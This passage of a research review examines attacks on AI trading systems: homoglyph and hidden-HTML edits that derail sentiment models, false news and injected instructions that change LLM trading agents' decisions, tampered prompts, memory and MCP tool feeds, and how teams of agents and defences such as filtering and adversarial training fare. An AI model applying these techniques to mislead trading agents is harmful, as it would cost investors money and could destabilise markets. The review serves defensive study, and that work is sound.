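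Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys the stocks that Stocknet expects to rise, and sells them a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the money left without an attack and 43% with one, a difference of $3,200. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives slightly different balances, $7,000 and $3,800, but the same difference.

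That loss is weak evidence of what an attack would cost a working trading firm. The strategy lost a quarter of its money without any attack, so nobody would have kept using it. Xie and colleagues tested the forecasts with random quote tweets but didn't run the trading simulation with them. If the simulated attacker also targeted only correct forecasts, every successful attack replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which would exaggerate the loss.

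In the IBM Research article, Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, said that a manipulator doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. The experiment doesn't support this, because both searches used the victim model to choose the words. Xie and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work and didn't test whether tweets written for one model would mislead another. According to the article, trading firms probably don't use these particular models.

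### Attacks on sentiment scores

Systems like the one by Rizvani and colleagues score sentiment with a separate model, so an attacker can target that score without knowing anything about the price forecaster. Older scoring methods count positive and negative words from a dictionary. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to reword negative sentences and fooled these methods nearly 99% of the time. Models like BERT, which use context, remained robust.

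That advantage did not last. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o, a newer language model, to paraphrase financial sentences while keeping their meaning. The paraphrases changed the sentiment predictions of FinBERT and FinGPT, another financial language model, for a substantial share of sentences in three public datasets.

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested the opposite weakness, where a sentence's meaning changes but the model's label doesn't. They changed a key financial term, for example from "profit" to "cost", and FinBERT's label stayed the same for 288 of 317 sentences. It labeled both a rise in a company's operating profit and a rise in its operating cost as positive.

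Cioboata and Bildea count each unchanged label as a successful attack, but in a trading system it could be harmless. If someone changes a true report of rising profit into a false report of rising costs, a "positive" label is still correct for the company. The result is more worrying for genuine news, because it suggests that FinBERT may misread a real headline about falling losses. Some of the swaps also don't clearly reverse the meaning, since a growing company's costs often rise with its revenue.

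### Look-alike characters and hidden text

Rizvani and colleagues used two attacks that don't require a search for words. One replaces Latin letters in a company's name with identical-looking characters from another alphabet, such as Cyrillic. A reader sees the usual name, but the computer receives different character codes. The language model may then fail to match the headline to the company, in which case the system ignores the headline.

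The other attack hides a short negative phrase in the headline's HTML. Readers don't see it in their browsers, but a program that extracts all the text passes it to the language model.

Rizvani and colleagues demonstrated both attacks on nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024. The language model matched eight of the original headlines to Nvidia, but none of the versions with look-alike characters. The hidden phrase lowered the nine headlines' average sentiment from 0.50 to −0.89. If all nine had counted towards the score, the seven-day average would have fallen by about 0.20.

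After the look-alike attack, 99.1% of the 6,012 test headlines failed to match the right stock. This slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the FinBERT version of the system matched only 90% correctly without an attack. The attack lowered the share of correct matches by about 89 percentage points.

The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines. That figure understates the effect, since the phrase can't turn an already negative headline negative. On average, it lowered the sentiment score by 1.03, more than half the width of the scale.

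### What one altered day did to the account

The system gained 19.22% over 14 months with news and 7.9% without it. To measure the damage, Rizvani and colleagues altered all the headlines about one stock on one day, reran the whole backtest, and compared the final returns. They repeated this for every stock on every day it had news.

| | Look-alike characters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in final return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
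| Average change when the target was Nvidia | −1.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

With $1 million in starting capital, the average loss was $36,700 from look-alike characters and $31,800 from hidden text. Altering the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 caused the largest loss from either attack. The system still gained about 1.5% in that simulation, so its owner might not have suspected anything.

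These are changes in the return over 14 months. Rizvani and colleagues call them annual in their abstract, and the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) does too. Converted to a yearly rate, the average loss from look-alike characters is about 3.1 points.

Some look-alike attacks raised the victim's final return. The largest increase, 4.58 points, came from altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February 2024, the day after the most damaging attack. Rizvani and colleagues don't say how many attacks raised the return, but their averages imply a minimum. The average change was −3.67 points, while the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 4.46. The increases must therefore have added about 0.4 points per trial on average. Since no increase exceeded 4.58 points, at least one trial in twelve must have raised the return.

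The hidden-text attack lowered the return in 77.3% of trials. The average change in return was almost equal in size to the average absolute change, so the return must have stayed the same in nearly all the other trials.

### Are the losses too large?

An average loss of 3.67 points seems too large for a single day's headlines. The news model added 11.3 points over the whole 14 months, so altering one day's headlines for one stock would have erased about a third of that gain.

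The trades that the altered headlines changed directly can't explain such a loss. If the system puts 10% of its capital into each position, and an attack keeps it out of a stock that rises 5% over the next week, the owner misses a gain of 0.5% of the capital. Losing 3.67% this way would require missing a rise of about 37%.

Most of the loss must therefore come from later trades, and Rizvani and colleagues describe such a cascade. But once the false scores have left the seven-day average, those trades should be no worse on average than the ones they replaced. The most likely explanation is that the unattacked run was lucky, as suggested earlier for the price-only system.

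The matching worst cases also suggest that the losses depend on this particular backtest. Look-alike characters delete a headline from the system's records, while hidden text turns it into bad news, but both caused a loss of exactly 17.7 points when applied to Tesla on 28 February. Both probably changed the same order, after which the rest of the simulation was identical. The date was near the start of the test, so the effects had more than a year to spread.

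A random control would help show whether the altered headlines did more harm than an innocent error would, but Rizvani and colleagues did not run one. For hidden text, they could have added a neutral or positive phrase of the same length. For look-alike characters, they could have deleted the same number of randomly chosen headlines.

They did, however, run the unattacked system with ten different language models, which gives a rough idea of its sensitivity. The final return ranged from 15.2% to 19.5%, with an average of 16.8%. FinBERT's 19.2% was the second highest. After an average look-alike attack, the FinBERT system returned about 15.5%, slightly more than the worst unattacked system. Choosing a different model could therefore reduce the return as much as the average attack did.

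The value of the news model is also uncertain. Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) write in *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction* that researchers still do not clearly understand how much news sentiment helps to predict stock prices. Some of the 11.3 points may be luck, and losing them in a simulation would not mean that a live system would lose as much.

### Other language models

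Rizvani and colleagues repeated the attacks on the other nine models. The table lists all ten in order of their return without an attack. The return columns give the average size of the change in final return, whether up or down.

| Model | Return without attack (%) | Headlines matched, before / after look-alike attack (%) | Change in return, look-alike (points) | Sentiments reversed by hidden text (%) | Average change in sentiment | Change in return, hidden text (points) |
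|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5 | 90.9 / 11.2 | 3.9 | 85.0 | −0.45 | 4.0 |
| FinBERT | 19.2 | 90.0 / 0.9 | 4.5 | 65.6 | −1.03 | 3.2 |
| FinGPT | 17.0 | 93.2 / 12.8 | 4.0 | 84.0 | −0.31 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 16.8 | 96.7 / 88.4 | 0.5 | 40.0 | −0.90 | 0.7 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5 | 95.0 / 46.4 | 2.2 | 86.4 | −1.01 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 94.9 / 36.0 | 2.6 | 45.0 | −0.04 | 2.7 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1 | 94.4 / 35.7 | 2.6 | 80.7 | −0.99 | 2.8 |
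| 4o-mini | 15.9 | 89.4 / 14.1 | 3.5 | 46.0 | +0.02 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 94.5 / 50.0 | 2.0 | 43.0 | −0.10 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2 | 91.3 / 12.1 | 3.8 | 86.0 | −0.52 | 3.9 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons through a problem before answering, resisted the look-alike attack best. Rizvani and colleagues say it recognised the Cyrillic characters and corrected for them. It lost at most 2 points to that attack, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 16 for FinGPT and FinLLaMA. But o3 Pro, a version that spends more computation on each answer, failed on about half the headlines, so reasoning doesn't guarantee protection. These tests date from mid-2025 and don't cover the stronger models released since.

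The figures for headlines are more reliable than those for trading. Rizvani and colleagues report that the look-alike attack affected o3 on 8.3% of days, but o3's share of correctly matched headlines also fell by 8.3 points. The two figures are equal for eight other models too. They should normally differ, since a day can have several headlines and a lost headline doesn't always change a trade. The 8.3% is probably a share of headlines, not days.

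The hidden-text results are more puzzling. The hidden phrase reversed 86% of o3 Pro's sentiments and lowered its average score by about 1, while 4o-mini's average score hardly moved. Yet the account using 4o-mini changed by 3.6 points and the one using o3 Pro by 2.4. Across the models, the trading damage from hidden text closely follows the damage from look-alike characters and has little to do with the change in sentiment. Someone should rerun the backtests before using the trading figures to choose a model.

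### Would altered headlines reach a real system?

Rizvani and colleagues downloaded headlines from Refinitiv, a commercial news provider, and altered them just before feeding them to the language model. The experiment therefore didn't test whether alterations made on a news site would remain in the text that reaches the model.

Rizvani and colleagues separately checked whether common software would remove hidden text or replace look-alike characters with ordinary ones. Of four popular web-scraping tools, only newspaper3k removed some of the hidden text, and none replaced the look-alike characters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB didn't filter out either by default. In September 2025, the researchers warned the makers of the platforms they had examined. A firm can add its own cleaning step, so the finding mainly concerns people who use these tools as supplied.

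The survey of 27 practitioners that Rizvani and colleagues ran after the experiments gives some idea of how many firms might be exposed. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and about half were quantitative researchers. Nineteen said news-driven trading with AI was at least somewhat common in their industry, but only nine said they used AI to score news sentiment or planned to.

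Firms that collect headlines themselves are the most exposed. Ten survey respondents said that in-house teams prepare the news for their models, and 16 named data providers (they could choose more than one answer). The survey can't show how common either arrangement is across the industry, because only 27 of the 83 people invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

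## False information given to language-model trading agents

In the systems described so far, a language model at most scores a headline, and fixed rules turn that score into a trade. In an LLM trading agent, the language model itself reads prices and news, decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and often sets the size of the order. A false report can therefore change a trade without first moving a seven-day average past a threshold.

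### How an agent trades

*TradeTrap* divides a language-model trading agent into four parts. The first gathers prices, news and social-media posts. The second turns them into a plan, guided by a prompt that states the agent's role and rules. The third records cash, holdings and past trades, and the fourth sends orders. Many agents also store earlier news and their own past reasoning in a memory and search it before each decision. To fetch data or place an order, the model calls tools, which are separate programs. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call tools published by other people.

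Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in 2026. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed, they report, though Interactive Brokers describes its service as "controlled by the client". Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review also by Wang and Saxena. These accounts are for ordinary investors. The AFM and Mercer surveys found that professional firms still rarely handed over the whole decision.

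### False instructions and false evidence

An attacker can try to mislead an agent with false instructions or false evidence. Prompt injection is text that gives the model new instructions, for example to disregard its trading rules. False evidence can mislead an agent that is still following its original instructions, as when an agent told to trade on news sells because of a false report.

Wang and Saxena compared the two on a small agent built around GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the agent received recent prices and technical indicators for one of 15 US stocks, its holdings and buying power, and a block of news. The simulated attacker could only post text publicly, and Wang and Saxena assumed that this text reached the news block. The posts were ordinary, readable sentences, unlike the invisible edits to headlines. An attack succeeded if the agent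 chose a different action or number of shares than it had without the added text. Including follow-up tests, the study covered about 10,000 decisions.

| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
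| **All false evidence** | **61.7%** |
| Instructions that claim special authority | 22.8% |
| Instructions that replace the agent's own | 16.9% |
| Instructions to bypass the trading rules | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All false instructions** | **13.8%** |

The agent had no tools, so instructions to misuse them could hardly work. Without that category, the average for instructions is 16.2%.

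Chance explains almost none of the gap. Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times without an attack, and its decision never changed. Alarming text alone isn't enough to explain it. A false report changed only 7% of decisions when it named a company other than the one the agent was considering.

The table's 3,750 runs with false evidence provide only about as much information as 375 runs, one for each combination of text and stock, because the ten runs of each combination usually gave the same result. Three stocks, for example, had a success rate of exactly 40%, as they would if 10 of the 25 texts always worked and 15 never did.

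The low success rate for instructions may not hold for other agents. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested both kinds of attack on a team of agents built on GPT-4.1. Instructions added to social-media posts produced the attacker's chosen trade in 24% to 30% of cases, and fabricated news articles did so in 19% to 22%. The difference was small enough to be chance, and the attacks entered through different members of the team, but the result gives no reason to think that trading agents in general resist instructions better than false news.

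### What makes a false report work

Two of Wang and Saxena's 25 texts changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Both reported a sudden scandal involving a company's top management. When Wang and Saxena removed the source or the signs of urgency from one of them, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. Hedging, such as calling a report unconfirmed, cut success by 60% to 80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility instead of evidence it can verify.

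That conclusion rests on very few trials, because Wang and Saxena tested each text in this experiment on one stock, with five runs per version. The edits may also have changed the claim itself. A report with no indication of when something happened could be old news, and one of the details they removed as a "source" was a halt in trading, which is itself a relevant fact.

The results also depended on the trade the agent had planned. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. False events changed 69% of planned holds and 100% of planned buys. Part of the gap for indicators arises because an attack counted as successful only if it changed the decision, and the invented indicators mostly favoured buying, which the agent was already going to do in the second group. The two groups also contained different companies,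 since the agent planned to hold ten of the stocks and buy the other five.

Wang and Saxena obtained a similar result by changing the agent's trading style. The attack's success rate averaged 70% against an aggressive version of the agent and 28% against a conservative one. The conservative setting blocked every attack on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but on average it gave no protection on the two it had planned to buy.

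Another test used false reports of 22 kinds of event. Reports about regulation or legal trouble changed 67% of decisions, while vague stories about a stock's momentum changed 26%. Good news usually worked better than bad. For example, false reports of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and those of weak earnings 22%, probably because the agent usually had no shares to sell. Of the decisions that changed, 87% moved in the direction the attacker intended.

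Wang and Saxena found that a false report changed every decision the agent made on the three stocks they tested, even when they surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. The other headlines repeated a dozen general market stories, and none contradicted the false report. Companies often deny false reports quickly, but the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to a denial.

### The attacker steers the trade, but the market decides the loss

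Wang and Saxena also ran the agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks. Each account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. The attacker sent either only good news or only bad news, and each false item of good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares.

Agents given false good news ended with an average of $1,309 more than unattacked agents. The results ranged from a loss of $698 on Apple to a gain of $4,904 on the chipmaker Micron. Without Micron, the average gain was $590. False bad news cost agents $309 on average, with results between a loss of $799 and a gain of $353. The attacker controlled what the agents bought or sold, but their profits depended on later price changes. The purchases prompted by good news also made the accounts riskier, increasing their largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

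A single false report made little difference. On average, it left the targeted agent with $30 more if the news was good and $125 more if it was bad.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, found an even weaker link between changed decisions and losses. Their program makes small changes to the figures, causes or tone in genuine news. It discards versions that differ too much from the original or look too much like misinformation, and increasingly favours the kinds of change that have altered the agent's decisions before. They tested the program on an agent that traded Bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023, and compared the program with three attacks adapted from other research.

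| Attack | Decisions changed | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.50% |
| *AutoRedTrader* | 16 of 60 | 22.27% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 13 of 60 | 44.18% |
| Pliny | 10 of 60 | 52.73% |
| LIFE | 9 of 60 | 39.86% |

The three other attacks raised the victim's return by 16 to 29 percentage points. With swings that large, the loss of 1.23 points under *AutoRedTrader* is not evidence of financial harm. Besides using false news, *AutoRedTrader* adds text to the agent's own prompt to make it overconfident or fearful of losses. Without access to the prompt, it changed 14 decisions.

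Na and colleagues measured how much each attack attempt cost a $100,000 trading account. One attack changed 97% of the decisions it targeted but cost the account only $43 per attempt on average. The median successful attack cost nothing, because the account couldn't sell short, so a false "sell" had no effect when it held no shares. Fabricated news articles raised the account's final value by an average of $4 per attempt.

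A sustained attack did more damage. Without an attack, the best-performing agent team beat buying and holding the same asset by 12.3 percentage points. Fabricated good news cut that lead to 0.3 points. The team's owner would still have earned about the market return, as with constant "up" forecasts, but the team's decisions added almost nothing to it.

### Tampering with prompts and records

Most of the attacks in *TradeTrap* require access to the agent's software. The framework tests an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which follows a fixed sequence. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in October 2025. The table gives their percentage returns, first without an attack and then with one.

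| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and posts | Control of the text the agent receives | 11.59 → 5.26 | 5.83 under attack |
| Prompt | Ability to edit the agent's instructions | 7.81 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.57 |
| Memory of past trades | Ability to write to its stored files | 7.81 → 1.88 | 0.99 → −0.17 |
| Reported holdings | Ability to alter the code that reads them | 7.81 → 9.83 | 0.91 → −61.02 |

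The adaptive agent gained 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news, so it did worse with false news than with none. The procedural agent has no matching run with genuine news, but it gained 5.83% under attack, well above the 0.91% and 0.99% it earned without an attack in the other tests. These results give no sign that false news reduced its returns.

The attack on reported holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The altered code showed the adaptive agent a holding of zero for a certain stock, so the agent kept buying it. The price rose, and the agent earned more than it would have without the attack. The procedural agent's reports always showed that it owned shares, so it kept selling shares it didn't have. It built up a large short position in a rising market, and its positions averaged more than six times the value of the account.

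In a separate test, a fake MCP tool server sent the adaptive agent false prices showing that Apple and Microsoft shares had fallen by about 60%. The agent bought both, then sold them a day later when the server reported a recovery. The following day, its written reasoning listed nine Apple shares that the agent had already sold. The false prices had led to an error in the agent's account of its holdings, which could affect later trades even after the data were correct again.

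These returns cover only one month, so differences of a few percentage points may be luck. They also leave out trading fees, which would have made the prompt attack more costly because it increased the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391. Someone who can rewrite an agent's prompt or records could probably also place orders directly, so the results may be more useful as a warning about software faults. An accidental error in the record of an agent's holdings could cause the same runaway selling.

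### Does a team of agents protect itself?

Some systems divide the work among several language-model agents. For example, one might read the news, another might study prices, and a third might trade based on their reports. If false information misleads one agent, the others might catch it, or they might repeat it and make it seem better supported.

Wang and Saxena tested a single agent and three kinds of team on eight stocks, using one text for each kind of false evidence. The single agent changed its action in 75% of runs. In a hierarchical team, three analysts reported to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader, and only 9% of the team's actions changed. A chain of news analyst, risk reviewer and trader changed its action in 28% of runs. In a peer debate, three analysts exchanged views for two rounds before the trader decided. This made one false report appear to be a consensus,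 and 74% of actions changed.

The hierarchical team did not filter out the false story, which still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run. Its trader received a cautious summary and usually declined to act on it. That may be good judgment or just reluctance to trade on any striking news. Giving the team true reports of similar events would have shown whether it still reacted to important news, but Wang and Saxena did not do this.

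Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how an attacker's social-media posts affected trading agents' returns. The agents traded Apple shares in November 2021 while the attacker added strongly negative posts, which made up 15% to 75% of the posts they read. In teams of agents, separate analysts for social media, news and company finances reported to one or more coordinators.

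| Design | Change in the month's return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.3 to −2.4 |
| One coordinator looking for good signs, one for bad | −0.1 to −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping roles | +0.1 to −1.1 |

Sua and colleagues included a control in which posts were randomly positive or negative. These random posts raised the return of the one-coordinator team by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Differences of a point or two between designs may therefore mean little, but the gap between the single agent and most of the teams is larger. The single agent also did worst when the researchers repeated the test with a different model.

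All of this comes from one stock in one month. The negative posts reduced returns because Apple was worth holding at the time.

Na and colleagues are less optimistic. They tested four designs for trading-agent teams on Bitcoin and the shares of four large US technology and car companies from January to March 2026. Three analyst agents covered prices, social media and news, and the attacker replaced a tenth of the news articles with fabricated ones. An attack succeeded if it led the team to make the attacker's chosen trade on a day when it would otherwise have done something else. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1.

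| How the team decides | Attack aimed at selling | Attack aimed at buying |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent decides from all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

The majority vote was the best defence against false reasons to sell but the worst against false reasons to buy. The other analysts rarely favoured selling, so they outvoted the misled one. But on 44.6% of the days in the buying test, at least one of them already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote created a majority. When the attacker misled two analysts with false news, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7%. With Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, the designs ranked differently again.

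No design helps much if the attacker controls the agent that makes the final decision. Na and colleagues added text to the input of the risk manager, the final decision-maker in a larger team of agents. The system then made the attacker's chosen trade in 95.5% of cases when the goal was to sell and 98.9% when it was to buy. This attack requires access to the system's internal messages, which someone who only posts online doesn't have.

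The studies' results differ partly because they measure different outcomes. Wang and Saxena count any changed action, Na and colleagues count only the attacker's chosen trade, and Sua and colleagues' table measures money. The studies also differ in which analysts receive the false text. Wang and Saxena's three analysts all read the same news feed, while in Na and colleagues' comparison the false articles reached only the news analyst.

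On average, however, Na et al. and Sua et al. both found teams harder to mislead than a single agent. In Na et al.'s tests with GPT-4.1, attacks meant to induce buying succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against teams. Wang and Saxena's peer debate is the main exception. A team seems to help when some members have independent evidence against the false report and the final decision gives that evidence weight. More agents reading the same post don't add independent evidence.

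### Stronger models

Wang and Saxena tried five of their most effective texts on two larger OpenAI models. The table gives the share of decisions that changed on five stocks.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false event (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A vague claim about sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
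| One claim attributed to several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **Average of all five texts** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators, probably because they contradicted the real ones in the same prompt. Nothing in its data contradicted the false events. GPT-5 resisted false events much better but did worse on the indicators. Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5's ability to reason before answering doesn't solve the problem. But some of the changes in GPT-5's decisions may have been ordinary variation. Wang and Saxena could not reduce the model's randomness as they did for the others, and they don't report how often its decisions changed without an attack.

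The effect of the false text also depended on how it was presented. In most of the study, a label marked the text as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, never changed its decision in response. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the news, it changed 46% of that model's decisions. Under the same conditions, it changed 60% to 72% of the decisions made by three cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. Tests that label the attack can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it would be in use.

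None of the models named in these studies was among the strongest on sale in December 2026, which included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Sua and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Qwen2.5, and Na and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3. *TradeTrap* doesn't name its model. Wang and Saxena's review tested the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole position after reading one false headline, and also after reading the fake press release from the Emulex hoax of 2000.

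Stronger models may do better, especially if they can search for confirmation before trading, but even they can't tell from the text alone whether a plausible report of an event is true. Results for small models remain relevant because many people will choose cheap, fast models for agents that trade often.

### Many agents reading one post

One misled agent with $20,000 to spend hardly affects the market. The larger worry is that thousands of agents might read the same post and make the same trade. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about "herding behavior" in a list of 13 questions about AI trading agents.

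Some evidence suggests that agents would react alike to false news. The same false headlines changed many decisions by models from three companies, although Wang and Saxena had chosen those headlines because they worked well on GPT-4o-mini. Published agents also resemble one another. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family in their original papers. None of the papers described a design that both records a news item's source and compares the item with other sources before trading.

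Those findings are about designs in research papers and may not apply to agents in use. Only seven of the 15 designs have released code, and none of that code can send an order to a broker. Some of it has also moved to newer models, including TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs, which now uses GPT-6 Sol by default.

For the same review, Wang and Saxena simulated a market and based the agents' trades on the decisions they had measured. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate simulation without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

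The decisions came from real models, but the crashes depended on how Wang and Saxena built the market. Every agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real agents hold different stocks, read different sources and take different amounts of time to decide. In Wang and Saxena's test, TradingAgents took more than four minutes to decide, long enough for a company to deny a report or for other traders to buy. The size of a crash also depends on how many shares the agents hold compared with how many other traders are willing to buy.

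Nobody has measured how many real accounts would act on the same post. If 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts did, and each placed a $16,000 order, as in Wang and Saxena's backtest, they would trade $24 million of shares in total. That would be a small amount for Apple, but it could sharply move the price of a thinly traded company.

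## Which defences work and what they cost

A firm can defend a trading system at its data sources, where data enter the system, inside the model, at the decision to trade, or across the whole account. Researchers have tested only a few of these defences on trading systems, and most of the tests measured forecasts or decisions rather than money made or lost.

### Checking where the data come from

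The most direct defence against a false price feed is to get the same prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. Nehemya and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. It would stop an attacker who controls one broker or one connection, but not someone who misleads a forecaster by placing orders on the exchange, because those orders are real and appear in every feed.

Subscribing to several price feeds may cost too much for an individual trader, and even untampered feeds differ because of technical faults and timing. Nehemya and colleagues' attack changes a $200 share price by only about 5 cents. If two brokers close each minute five seconds apart, ordinary price movements alone make their closing prices differ by about 3.5 cents, so an alarm set at 5 cents would go off by mistake about once every seven minutes. Comparing prices over a whole 25-minute window gives a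 much clearer signal, since the attack raises the typical difference to about 6 cents, but by then the system may have traded on several false forecasts. Regulators can wait, and could compare many brokers' records after something suspicious happens.

A digital signature lets a trader confirm that a price message came from the broker and that nobody altered it on the way. Checking the signature takes a fraction of a millisecond, which matters only to the fastest traders. A dishonest or hacked broker can still sign false prices.

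News has the same problem. The false tweet of 2013 came from the AP's real account, so checking its origin would not have exposed it. Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims that the company has signed or filed, for example in EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. This would require infrastructure that doesn't yet exist, and agents would miss genuine early reports. Another proposal is to wait until several sources confirm a story, but the sources must be independent, because an attacker can post one claim from several accounts. Under either rule, agents would give up some of the profit from trading early. Wang and Saxena did not test either rule.

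Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors record where and when they obtained each headline, and store both its original code and the version readers saw. These records would help a firm find hidden text after a bad trade and trace where it entered, but they wouldn't prevent the trade.

### Filtering prices and text

A detector checks incoming data for signs of an attack. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on price windows, after adding their attack pattern to 10% of them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new window according to the most similar windows in its training data, failed to detect the altered windows. A neural network detected more of them but also raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the test data moved further from the training period, so a firm would have to retrain them every few weeks.

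These results are poor considering how much help the detectors had. Nehemya and colleagues trained them on the exact pattern the attacker used and assumed that the defender knew how common altered windows were. In real trading, attacks would be much rarer than one window in ten, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a detector catches 60% of altered windows and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If a tenth of all windows are altered, two alarms in five are correct. If only one window in a thousand is altered, about one alarm in 170 is correct.

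A cheaper check is to keep a record of past prices and look for any that later change. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep each false price the same over time, as in the attacks that Su and colleagues tested, which did only modest damage. The check can't detect a price that was false from the start and never changes.

Text is easier to clean when the attack leaves a recognisable trace. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a module that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble before the language model reads a headline. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, which is negligible for a system that trades once a day.

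The module works only for the substitutions on its list. An attacker could, for instance, replace a lower-case "l" with a vertical bar, and changing every bar back to an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators. Similarly, a program that removes text marked as hidden may keep text that is invisible because of its size or colour.

False news in ordinary language leaves no such trace. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that sees only the text can't separate a fabricated report of an executive's arrest from a true one, because the two can have identical wording. A filter that blocked more false reports would therefore also block more true ones. They recommend measuring how many attacks still succeed when a filter blocks a fixed share of genuine news.

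That share is hard to measure without genuine news of the same kind. Wang and Saxena report almost no false positives for their hierarchical team of agents, but they base this on ordinary decisions about eight stocks. Only one of those decisions was a trade, and none involved true reports of dramatic events.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

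minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum of L(x + d, y) over all changes d no larger than e ]

In adversarial training, developers run an attack such as FGSM or PGD on each batch of examples, adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered data, and repeat. The correct answers stay the same, so the model learns to give the right forecast despite the change. Every round requires extra gradient calculations, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

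Nehemya and colleagues used a simpler version of adversarial training, in which they added their prepared attack pattern to some of the training data, kept the correct labels and retrained the forecaster. When altered examples made up 40% of the data, the targeted fooling rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but the forecaster's accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. They concluded that this kind of training doesn't suit trading.

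Retraining protects the forecaster better than it appears from the 70% figure. If the retrained forecaster predicts "up" for half of the clean windows, the attack now changes about 40% of its "down" forecasts, compared with about 85% before. But retraining also lowers accuracy from 67% to 58%. If price moves are equal in size, this cuts the average profit per trade by more than half before trading costs, and the firm loses that profit even if nobody attacks.

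By a rough calculation, retraining improves average accuracy only if the firm is under attack more than about 80% of the time. This assumes that the attack is equally likely to flip right and wrong "down" forecasts, in which case accuracy under attack is about 53% for the original model and 55% for the retrained one. Retraining therefore raises accuracy by two points during an attack and lowers it by nine the rest of the time.

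### When adversarial training improves forecasts

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, used the same idea for a different purpose, to improve forecasts on ordinary data. Their LSTM fitted past prices well, but its forecasts on new ones improved little, a problem called overfitting. They reasoned that a closing price is partly due to chance, so a good model should give the same forecast if the price had been slightly different.

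They did not alter the prices. The network condenses each stock's recent history into a short list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies those by weights to produce a score s. A positive score predicts a rise. The attack changes the list by a total size of e in the direction that raises the loss most. Let y be +1 if the price rose and −1 if it fell. The loss on the original example is

max(0, 1 − y · s)

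and the loss on the altered one is

max(0, 1 − y · s + e · ‖w‖)

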